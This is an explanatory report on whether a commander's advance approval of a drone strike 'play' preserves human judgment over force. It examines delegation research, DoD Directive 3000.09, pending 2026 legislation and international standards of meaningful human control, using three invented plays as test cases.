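# Whether Approving a Lethal Play in Advance Preserves Human Judgment over the Use of Force

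## What approving a play means

In the control of uncrewed military vehicles, a play is a named, ready-made plan that a person selects, adjusts and approves, and that a team of machines then carries out, choosing the remaining details itself. The term comes from team sports. In American football, a quarterback calls out the name of a play and the other ten players run it without further instruction because they have all learned what the name stands for. Armed forces want to direct drones the same way, because one operator cannot steer eight aircraft by joystick but can order them to run a plan already stored in their software. When the plan includes firing weapons, the approver (the commander or operator who authorizes a play before it runs) makes a decision about killing while some of the details are still unsettled. How much the approver decides depends on which details are left to the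 software.

The idea began as a way to reduce the number of people needed to control drones. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) noted that drones then flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers each. Part of that work was for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which wanted one person to control five or more armed aircraft. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reported that operators could use "play" commands to manage a dozen simulated vehicles guarding a base. Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft From Concept to Combat Readiness* still uses the sports metaphor, describing a test in which a human "quarterback" managed several autonomous aircraft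 while flying another.

In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touched instructions into machine action (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose office helps run the contest, wants commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. The Pentagon announced on November 19 that the program had advanced, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), but it will publish the results only when the contest ends. None of this is a swarm that organizes itself. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defense institute RUSI, describes current technology as one operator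 running many platforms and adds that nobody has used swarms at any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

### From the menu to the strike

Miller and colleagues built their design on a task model, a branching chart of everything the aircraft can do, which the operator's screen and the planning software both use. The top entry, "Perform Mission", divides into kinds of mission. One of these is a ground attack, which divides into flying in, attacking the target and flying out. Some branches are compulsory and others optional. A ground attack may include suppressing the enemy's air defenses, for which the chart lists three options: artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. The chart takes the place of pilots' general knowledge of what a ground attack involves, which they have before they are briefed on a particular one.

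The operator starts by selecting a play. The prototype's opening screen offered three, including "Airfield Denial". This choice rules out many options but isn't detailed enough to fly, so the operator next fills in the details. Airfield Denial requires four (a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point), which the operator sets on a map. If time allows, the operator can also choose the aircraft, formation, altitude limits and waypoints before pressing "Finish Plan". As few as five selections were enough to produce a workable attack.

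Pressing the button hands the unfinished plan to a planning program, which completes it within whatever the operator has fixed. The program also checks that the plan is feasible and reports any conflict, such as a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range. The operator reviews the result and can accept it, modify it or take back earlier choices. Once the plan is acceptable, a further program runs it, adjusting it from moment to moment in flight. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, mentions that the system, which he calls Playbook, submitted its finished plan for approval either before or during execution, so approval need not come first.

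According to Miller and colleagues, an operator who approves a play authorizes any variation of the sub-tasks that fall under its name. In their example, a pilot who orders an uncrewed wingman to "Reconnoiter" an area leaves the route and speed to the machine. The operator therefore approves a range of possible events. Every usable play leaves some details open, and better engineering would not change this, because a plan that fixed everything, down to a wing-flap setting of 3.17 degrees at a given hundredth of a second, would be out of date before take-off.

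The designers frequently required the human to designate the target, even though they wrote that the planning software might be able to choose it. The restriction was therefore a decision about who should choose, and a later designer can decide otherwise. The 2002 system was only a prototype, and its makers had not yet tested it with human operators in a realistic simulation.

### How much the approver hands over

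Miller's *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five ways a supervisor can instruct a subordinate, human or machine, each with a matching duty for the subordinate. The examples in the right-hand column are his, slightly shortened.

| The supervisor gives | The subordinate must | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A goal: a state of the world to bring about | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it is impossible | Destroy this airfield |
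| A plan: a series of actions | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report | Fly an airfield-denial mission |
| A negative constraint: something to avoid | Avoid it, or report | Do not fly through this valley |
| A stipulation: something the plan must include | Include it, or report | Use this target and this rendezvous point |
| A policy: a statement of what is worth more and what less | Get the most value under that statement | Weather data for the reconnaissance task counts 0.8, other weather data 0.2 |

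A supervisor can combine these kinds of instruction, and the airfield prototype used plans with stipulations. For weapons, a goal and a plan differ greatly. A goal leaves the means open, while a plan binds the subordinate to a method even if it works out badly. Policies suit commands that a supervisor must issue long in advance, for circumstances nobody can foresee. Miller's working example of a policy allocated battlefield communications bandwidth, where a wrong ranking delays a message.

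None of the five settles how much the subordinate may do without asking. Miller treats that as a separate dimension in his Air Force paper and illustrates it with a business trip. A traveler who says "Get me to LAX on Monday" hands over a larger task than one who dictates the website and the type of flight, but either may insist on seeing the booking before the assistant pays for it. Miller's other two dimensions are the size of the task and the resources the subordinate may use, and he concedes that the three are not entirely independent.

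He divides a subordinate machine's freedom to act into seven levels. With full authority, the machine acts and need not report. With "inform" authority, it must report, but the supervisor cannot intervene. Under "override" it proceeds unless the supervisor steps in, and under "approval" it must submit a plan and wait for permission. Under "recommend" it proposes a plan, and the supervisor decides what to do and who will do it. Under "monitor" it only comments on the supervisor's own plan. At the last level, nothing is delegated.

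Military writers use looser terms. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire until a person consents, and "on the loop" if the weapon proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. These come close to Miller's approval and override, though he warns that nothing guarantees a person can override in time. In his scheme, authority is also set separately for each task, so a claim that a human is in the loop is incomplete unless it names the task. In one of his examples, a drone needs approval to take off, has full authority over its route, and may only make recommendations about photographing the target.

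### Three invented plays

In an invented example, eight armed drones under one operator enter an engagement area measuring 10 km by 10 km. An engagement area is a bounded space, usually with a time limit, in which a commander has authorized force.

Play A runs for 40 minutes. The operator has marked six missile launchers in one column, and the drones may strike only those six. The software decides which drone attacks which launcher, from what direction and in what order.

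Play B also runs for 40 minutes, with the same drones in the same box, but the operator marks nothing. The play specifies one type of launcher, and the drones strike any launcher of that type they find.

Play C is a standing order that lasts 48 hours. Whenever a radar switches on, the Play B attack starts without further input from the operator.

An operator could approve all three plays on the same screen with the same click. In Miller's terms, Play A is a plan with six stipulated targets, and the open variables mostly concern flying. In Play B the target is also an open variable. The operator has stipulated a description, which the software will apply to objects the operator has never seen. The operator cannot know whether the box holds two launchers or twenty, or whether one of them is parked beside a clinic. Play C leaves the time of attack open as well. Its window is seventy-two times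 as long as that of the other two, and a field that was empty when the commander approved the play may hold a refugee camp by the second night.

In one sentence of his Air Force paper, Miller imagines standing rules of engagement under which a human operator must always approve weapons release, and concludes that the machine can have approval authority at most for any task that includes it. (Rules of engagement are a state's or commander's orders on when and how forces may use force.) Play A satisfies such a rule fairly easily. Play B satisfies it only if approving the play counts as approving every release inside it, and on that reading Play C passes too. If the rule requires separate approval of each target, Play A may still pass, since the operator picked out the six launchers, but B and C fail. Miller's sentence fits either reading, and much of the dispute over plays is about which one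 is right.

### The rules that every strike must meet

An attack must satisfy the law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, whatever technology is used. The law's three basic rules for attackers appear in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the principles behind these rules as binding.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, and to tell them apart from civilians and civilian objects. In the example, a drone must not mistake a crane truck for a launcher.

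Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Whether an attack on a launcher is proportionate depends on who is near it at the time and on the military value of destroying it, which can change within minutes. That value falls, for example, if the crew abandons the launcher.

The people who plan or decide on an attack have a duty of precaution that continues after a play is approved. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

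Rules of engagement apply in addition to the law. They can be stricter, for example by requiring a colonel to approve any strike in a town, but they cannot permit what the law forbids.

### The question and the two answers

Two standards apply to the person who approves a play. Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The standard in the international debate is meaningful human control, which requires that people, not software, control the use of force in substance. Does approving a strike play or an engagement area in advance meet these standards, and does the answer differ between Play A, Play B and Play C? Anyone who answers yes must also say who is responsible when a play kills the wrong people.

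The argument that advance approval preserves human judgment starts from the fact that commanders have always authorized force in advance and in general terms. An officer who sends out a patrol does not approve each shot. Miller draws on this history, arguing that the supervisor keeps overall responsibility, has to know the subordinate's limits, and must give closer instructions when in doubt about them. In *Trust and Delegation* (2014), he also describes delegation as a kind of contract under which a subordinate who stays within the bounds the supervisor set escapes blame. It seems to follow that the supervisor is to blame for what happens within those bounds, which means there is an identifiable person to hold legally responsible. Explicit instructions also provide a standard for checking the machines, which can then interrupt the operator when events depart from the plan. And an hour spent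 over a map with a legal adviser may involve more judgment than a four-second approval based on a video image. If so, what counts is whether the approver set the bounds tightly enough to foresee what could happen within them.

The argument that approving a play does not preserve human judgment can start from the same paper. Miller observes that brief orders work between people because people share many unspoken rules, which he calls a "backplane". A football captain does not have to tell the team not to shoot the opposing players. A machine has only the background its makers have given it, and in 2014 Miller thought that supplying a full and consistent set of rules was extremely hard. Software has since become far better at filling in what an instruction leaves unsaid, but the objection applies even when the software behaves sensibly. The officer's patrol consists of people, who can look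 at a launcher beside a clinic and hold their fire, so they are still exercising judgment when the shot is fired. In Play B, the last human judgment was about a type of vehicle and a square on the map, and nobody has weighed the harm of hitting this launcher at this minute. Critics add that approvals given many times a day become a rubber stamp. A defender of plays can reply that in Play A the operator looked at all six launchers less than an hour before the last strike. That reply does not work for Play C, where the approver may be asleep when the radar comes on.

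## What the US directive on autonomous weapons requires

The Defense Department first issued Directive 3000.09, an internal policy, in 2012. The latest public version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds everyone in the department, from the officials who buy a weapon to the commanders who use it.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. The deadline was September 3, but no updated text had become public by early December. The memorandum does not require the department to publish one, so a new version may exist that outsiders cannot read. Until one is published, they can only test a play against the 2023 wording.

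That wording matters to people who fear a hurried rewrite. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth on June 12 about safeguards he did not want the department to weaken. He listed limits on where a weapon may operate, the ability to stop it, and resistance to enemy manipulation. A person who approves a play relies on all three afterward.

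### How the directive classes the three plays

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

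The six launchers in Play A's column are a discrete group, so the system is semi-autonomous when it runs this play. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to track and identify targets, prioritize the selected ones, time its fire and guide the munition to its target, provided the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. In Play A, the software makes no decisions beyond these.

The class depends on intent, though, and drones can still hit the wrong launcher. Suppose the column scatters after approval and a seventh launcher of the same type drives into the box. Drones that have tracked the six marked vehicles without a break can ignore it, but drones that lost them and are searching again by shape cannot, and from then on Play A works much like Play B. The directive accepts a similar risk with homing missiles that lock on after launch, classing them as semi-autonomous if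 tactics and procedures maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. That condition is harder to meet over 40 minutes with moving vehicles than over a short missile flight.

Play B names a type of launcher, which the definition expressly excludes. The software finds the individual vehicles and decides to strike them, so the system is autonomous in this mode. The directive's examples suggest that limiting the play to one box and the next 40 minutes doesn't change this. A flight of aircraft, a tank formation and a flotilla are groups somebody has picked out, whereas nobody has picked out the launchers in Play B's box. The case for treating the launchers as such a group would be stronger if reconnaissance had just shown six of them in the box and nothing else like them, but the directive has no rule on how fresh or complete such knowledge must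 be.

Play B would become semi-autonomous if every drone had to send its find to the operator and wait for consent, because the operator would then be selecting the targets. On Miller's scale of authority, a machine that needs approval for each target is semi-autonomous. A machine that proceeds unless someone overrides it is an autonomous weapon under supervision, which the directive calls "operator-supervised", meaning that its design lets operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

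Play C is autonomous for the same reason as Play B, but it is unclear what activates the system because the glossary does not define "once activated". It could be the commander's approval of the standing order, in which case the last human act may come nearly 48 hours before the strike, or it could be the radar signal, in which case no person activates the system.

The class decides who must approve the weapon. An autonomous weapon normally needs the consent of three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The exemptions are narrow. They cover:

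- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that strike equipment, as opposed to people, to stop a sudden or massed attack on a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft;
- supervised weapons that strike equipment to defend deployed drones;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Plays B and C are attacks that send drones out to destroy launchers whether or not those launchers are firing at anything, so the exemption for local defense does not cover them. The exemption for defending drones does not cover Play C either. Its wording is not confined to attacks already under way, and the radar in Play C may guide missiles against the drones, but the play then strikes every launcher of the type in a box of 100 square kilometers, which is an offensive search whatever triggered it. The exemption also requires an operator-supervised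 system. That requirement is weaker than it sounds because it describes what the design lets an operator do, so a system still meets it when its operator is asleep.

### What one new play does to the whole system

The senior review covers the whole weapon system, including all its modes. A system loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons if its makers intend any of its modes to work autonomously, and the directive expressly requires review of systems with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. If a drone team's library holds thirty versions of Play A and one Play B, the whole system must go through the review, though it would be exempt without Play B.

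Once a system has been approved, the approval may not cover later additions to the library. The directive requires a new review if the algorithms, intended mission sets, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that the system falls outside the scope of the approval. The table applies that test to a system approved for Play B in open country. The right-hand column is an inference from the text, since the department has published no such rulings.

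| Change | What differs | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The same attack with new flight routes | Nothing on the list | The old approval covers it |
| A second type of launcher | Target set | New review if the types differ substantially |
| The same search over a town | Operating environment | New review |
| A radar trigger and a 48-hour window (Play C) | Mission set, probably algorithms | New review and new testing |
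| The enemy starts to use decoys | Expected countermeasures | Possibly a new review, though the play is the same |

The requirement depends mostly on the word "substantially," which the directive does not define. The list does not include duration, so an official who extended Play B from 40 minutes to 48 hours, with no trigger, would have to argue about whether a longer search is a different mission. The directive created a working group that advises on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when a military service or agency asks. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, described the group as a clearing house for people unsure about systems they were developing.

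A new play can need testing even if it needs no review, and this holds for semi-autonomous systems too. After a weapon's first operational tests, further changes must be checked to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers must identify any new "operating state", and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests of how the system behaves in it. The glossary defines an operating state only as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, so it is unclear whether a play counts as one. There is a good case that Play C does, because it adds a step from waiting to attacking that no person triggers. A change to the table of such steps may require testers to retest the whole system.

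All of this assumes that somebody modifies the system. With the software sought in the Defense Innovation Unit's prize contest, an operator could make a new play in ten minutes without an engineer changing the code. The 2023 directive has no rule for that case. The closest rule applies to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations in a region or a field such as special operations. They must use these weapons in a manner consistent with the weapons' design, testing, operator training and approval. Under that rule, the reviewers in effect approve a range of targets, places and conditions, and a play that an operator composes in the field complies only if it stays within that range. The person approving the play would have to know those limits, but the directive doesn't require the screen to show them.

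Combatant commanders must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that takes it out of the exempt categories without specific approval. A unit that bought drones for Play A and then let them hunt by type without that approval would break this rule, even if the drones had always been able to do so.

### What the design must allow

The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to the design of both classes of weapon. It doesn't require a particular person to make a particular decision at a particular time, and the word "appropriate" leaves the amount of judgment open.

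The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that engages targets without further human input, and the department set up a procedure for approving such weapons, which would be pointless if every shot needed consent. The instructions to reviewers support the case for plays even more strongly. Before formal development, officials must verify that the design allows for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". Judgment during planning therefore counts, including the judgment used in approving a play over a map.

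Department officials describe the directive differently in public. One told NOTUS in June 2026 (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The phrase "in the loop" does not occur in the 2023 text. If the official meant, as the phrase usually does, that a person approves each strike, the statement is wrong about every weapon the directive calls autonomous. It can be right only if approving a play counts as approving each strike inside it, which is disputed.

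The directive sets some conditions on what a machine may do after approval. Testing, training and doctrine must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. An engagement area with a time limit, like Play B's, is close to what the directive requires. Its drones must stop after 40 minutes and may not follow a launcher out of the box.

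But the commander sets the limits. The directive sets no maximum duration or area, so 48 hours is allowed if the commander intended it. The weapon must stop or ask only when it can't keep within its constraints. Suppose a refugee camp fills the field on the second night of Play C. If the commander entered a rule against striking near groups of people, and the drones can detect them, the drones must stop or ask. If the commander never thought of a camp, the strike is still within the stated time and area. The directive would probably treat the resulting deaths as an "unintended engagement", a term that includes civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements to acceptable levels, but they don't have to eliminate them.

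The rules for the operator's screen are more concrete. The screen must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they must take and which the system will take. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules suit plays rather well. A good screen for Play B would show the operator that the software will choose the launchers. But the rules concern the system's status more than the target's surroundings. They don't expressly require a picture of each launcher, an estimate of the software's confidence, or a warning about the clinic next door.

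### What the approver owes

A separate paragraph requires the people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the official account, described this as a duty that the revision kept from the earlier version. The duty applies directly to whoever approves a play, because approving a play authorizes the use of the weapon. An approver who presses the button for Play B after hearing that a clinic has opened in the box would have trouble meeting this duty, however good the software is.

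For weapons that use AI, the directive requires the approver to exercise judgment, not just to have the means to do so. It incorporates the department's AI ethical principles, and under the first of them personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the use of AI. Combatant commanders must employ AI in weapons consistently with those principles. The directive therefore regulates more than engineering. The services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment.

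The directive provides no way to tell whether a given approver exercised judgment. Reviewers can establish that the screen is clear, the abort button works and the training course is adequate. But if an operator approves Play B in two seconds without looking at the map, the operator has used none of these, and the system still meets the design rule. The directive sets no minimum time for approval, does not list what the approver must have seen, and does not require a record of the reasons. It does call for auditable technology, which could yield a log of what was on the screen. That log would help an investigator afterwards, but it would not show what the approver had thought about.

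Supervision of the AI principles is also understaffed. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The senior review and its waiver

The review is the directive's strongest check on Plays B and C. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, conduct the review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

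At the development stage they must verify, among other things, that the system stays within its set time and area, and that its design and the plan for using it account for risks to "non-targets", meaning people and things the commander doesn't want to hit. Before fielding, they must verify that the screens, training and tactics have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment, and that tests have assessed the weapon's performance under realistic conditions. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the way people use the weapon, and lawyers must have completed a review of it.

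In a serious review of Play B, the officials would examine how the software tells a launcher from a crane truck and what the approver can learn about the box beforehand. Both questions affect whether advance approval involves real judgment. But the officials answer them once for the system, perhaps years before an operator draws a box around a particular valley, so they cannot weigh who lives there. The review can therefore establish that a person could responsibly approve a play like this, and the approver still has to judge each particular use.

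The review also begins late. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the directive doesn't cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. The directive's definition of fielding also excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The department could therefore run Play B on a test range for some time before the first review is due. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop in 2023 that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Nobody outside the department can say with confidence whether it has ever approved a strike play like B or C, or on what conditions.

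The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and any official who takes part in the review may request the waiver. A waiver removes the requirement of senior approval and the list of things to verify, but the design rule and the duty of care stay in force. If Play B received a waiver, the developing service would decide on its own whether the design allows enough human judgment, but it would still have to conduct the legal review that the directive requires. The fiscal 2026 defense act includes a provision on autonomous weapons waivers, which LawAI, a legal research group, considers one of the act's notable parts.

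### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already contained the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also required weapons to finish engagements within a time consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator for input. The 2023 revision extended this requirement to geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints. For plays this is the most useful change, because designers must now make the drones stay within the play's geographic boundary.

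The revision also dropped a rule that affected Play A. The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already chosen. The 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still limits it to targets an operator has selected, so a Play A drone that loses its radio link gains no new authority. But designers no longer have an explicit rule for that situation.

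Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed their timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. He also said the directive prohibits no particular weapon. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, criticizes the policy for this, arguing that a procedure for approving these weapons is no substitute for binding limits on them. The two accounts are compatible. The directive places important limits on individual plays, such as the duty to stop at the edge of the box, but three officials could still approve Play C without violating it.

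### The dispute over what counts as the weapon

With the directive due for a rewrite, analysts have argued about its definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the test for an autonomous weapon concerns what a system does, not what it is made of, yet people apply it to the munition. In CSIS's view, the software that directs many drones can also select and engage targets, and the directive should cover any "agent" that does so, whether it is inside a munition or is the program that commands one.

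CSIS's proposal to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill matters for plays, because the software that runs them is such an agent. The present directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which gives a vendor a weak argument that its playbook is exempt as planning software that sends orders to weapons. Each drone, considered alone, would be semi-autonomous because it strikes only the launcher assigned to it, and nobody would have reviewed the program that selects the targets. But an assignment from software is not selection by an operator, and the department's general definition of a weapon system includes the equipment a weapon needs in order to work. CSIS's wording would rule out the vendor's argument, but it would also cover much more, including, on a generous reading, a program that merely ranks targets for a person to consider.

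Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, agrees that the definitions cause trouble, since no one can settle on what "autonomous weapons" means, but favors updating them rather than rebuilding them. The existing distinction between a discrete group and a type works well enough for the three plays. It becomes unclear when a reconnaissance program proposes "these six launchers" and the operator accepts the list with one click. The operator has formally selected a discrete group, so Play A's label applies, but the software has in substance done what it does in Play B, with a confirmation added at the end.

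The presidential memorandum is unlikely to settle this by itself. It requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This definition again concerns an ability, so Play C would meet it if somebody could watch the play, even if nobody did.

### Where the defense bill stands

Congress could write a standard of human judgment into law, which the department could not revise on its own. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for this in a letter to the armed services committees, objecting that the key phrase is undefined and that the department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but that a law on the human role in decisions to use force was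 a good example of where Congress could make a difference.

According to Just Security, five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin had introduced one in March. The summary from Sen. Slotkin's office (2026) lists three uses of AI that her bill would prohibit, including the launch of nuclear weapons. Her bill would also bar the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and supervision, according to Responsible Statecraft. The added word "supervision" would matter for Play C, because someone who approved the play on Monday may have exercised judgment then but is not supervising it while asleep on Tuesday night.

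The Senate Armed Services Committee then wrote provisions of this kind into its version of the annual defense authorization bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* quotes a requirement that the department "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Most of that wording comes from the directive, but the directive's main rule requires a design that allows judgment, while the committee's text requires people to exercise it. Under that text, a commander who let operators approve plays without reading them would be in breach even if the screen were well designed.

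The committee also adopted an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly on "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) presents it as a way to keep lethal authority with humans. Small Wars Journal (2026) went further, describing it as effectively overriding the president's order by blocking any removal of people from the chain of decisions that leads to a strike. That may overstate its effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", and NOTUS noted that the text does not set out what that judgment would look like. A department lawyer could argue that the commander exercises that judgment when drawing the box for Play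 B, and nothing in the bill answers that argument. The bill's requirement to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress may be more useful in practice, because it would produce evidence about how approved plays go wrong.

In the House, an Armed Services subcommittee's text had a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, but ARI complained that the House draft did nothing to strengthen human oversight. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's version failed to reach the floor in a 50 to 46 vote, according to the watchdog group POGO, which expected negotiators from the two chambers to work from the House bill and the Senate committee's text. On October 15, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing those two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. A week later, the Center for American Progress'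 *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards in the final bill. By then, one Senate committee had endorsed the Senate's wording on human judgment, but the House had not.

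## What international documents mean by human control

Outside the Pentagon, the usual standard is meaningful human control, which no treaty defines. Its meaning comes from non-binding documents by campaigners, researchers, the Red Cross and a UN expert group. Most of these documents would allow a person to decide part of an attack in advance and leave the rest to software, but they differ on how much the software may decide.

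### Control over individual attacks

Article 36, a London organization that campaigns on weapons, has called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". Taken literally, this is the hardest demand for an approver to meet. Whether Play B meets it depends on how much one attack can include, and lawyers disagree about that. If every strike is a separate attack, the operator, who chose only a type of vehicle and a box, controls none of them individually. If the whole play is one attack, a single approval may be enough.

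*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for diplomats by Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, sets out what the demand for human control might involve. It starts from two premises. The first is that most people reject a machine that applies force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't controlling anything in substance. Under the second premise, an operator who approves Play B without looking at the map lacks real control, but so does one who consents to twelve separate strikes in a minute. So a separate click for every launcher would not by itself satisfy Article 36.

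Roff and Moyes list four elements of control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, with a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

The third element matters most for advance approval. A person must start the process while the information behind the decision "is still relevant". For Play B, what an operator learns by surveying the box probably stays relevant for 40 minutes, but the information the commander used to approve Play C on Monday is probably out of date by Tuesday night, when the refugee camp has been set up.

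The elements of meaningful human control are less strict than the phrase suggests. Roff and Moyes allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the setting, and they accept that another system, not only a person, may intervene. In an empty desert, two-day-old information might be good enough for Play C. Roff and Moyes also concede that the word "meaningful" mostly marks a concept that still needs defining, and that where to draw the line is a political decision.

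### What a person can fix beforehand

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, took a more practical approach. Their joint report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), traces the problem to how these weapons work. Something in the surroundings triggers the strike, so the user doesn't know or choose the specific target, time or place. Play B fits this description well.

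The report recommends combining three kinds of control. The first covers the weapon's parameters of use: the type of target, the task, the duration, the area and the effects, along with a way to deactivate it. The second covers the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out while it operates. The third covers the interaction between person and machine, so that the user can supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

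All of the first kind can be done before launch, and a good play editor would prompt the user for most of it. The second is harder, because an operator can pick an empty valley for Play B but usually can't stop a bus from driving into it. Where civilians may come and go, control depends on supervision, so the approver's job lasts until the play ends. An approver could directly apply the legal minimum set by Boulanin and colleagues, which is that the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in an attack and be able to limit them as the law requires.

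In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposes two further rules about targets. It asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to let the rest attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects can gain and lose their status as lawful targets, which is a problem for advance approval. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stops being one when they get off. Approval to strike it may therefore be right at noon and wrong by one o'clock, whereas a missile launcher is still military by nature two days later.

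The targets in Plays B and C pass this test. The rule against targeting people does not obviously protect the launcher's crew, because the software looks for the vehicle and not for the people in it. Neither rule protects the clinic next door. Because a launcher stays military by nature, the Red Cross proposals prevent approvals from going stale through a change in the target's status. Approvals can still go stale when the number of civilians nearby changes.

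### What the expert group wrote

The main forum for these questions is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) works by consensus. In 2023 the group agreed that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. From 2024 its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, compiled such points into a "rolling text" that he revised after each round. A November 2024 draft would have prohibited systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgment, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

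In the December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the prohibition has become a requirement. This version describes an autonomous weapon as one that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening in those steps. It adds that a system still counts as autonomous if an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". The approver of Play B sets such parameters, so under this text, approving the play does not stop the weapon from counting as autonomous.

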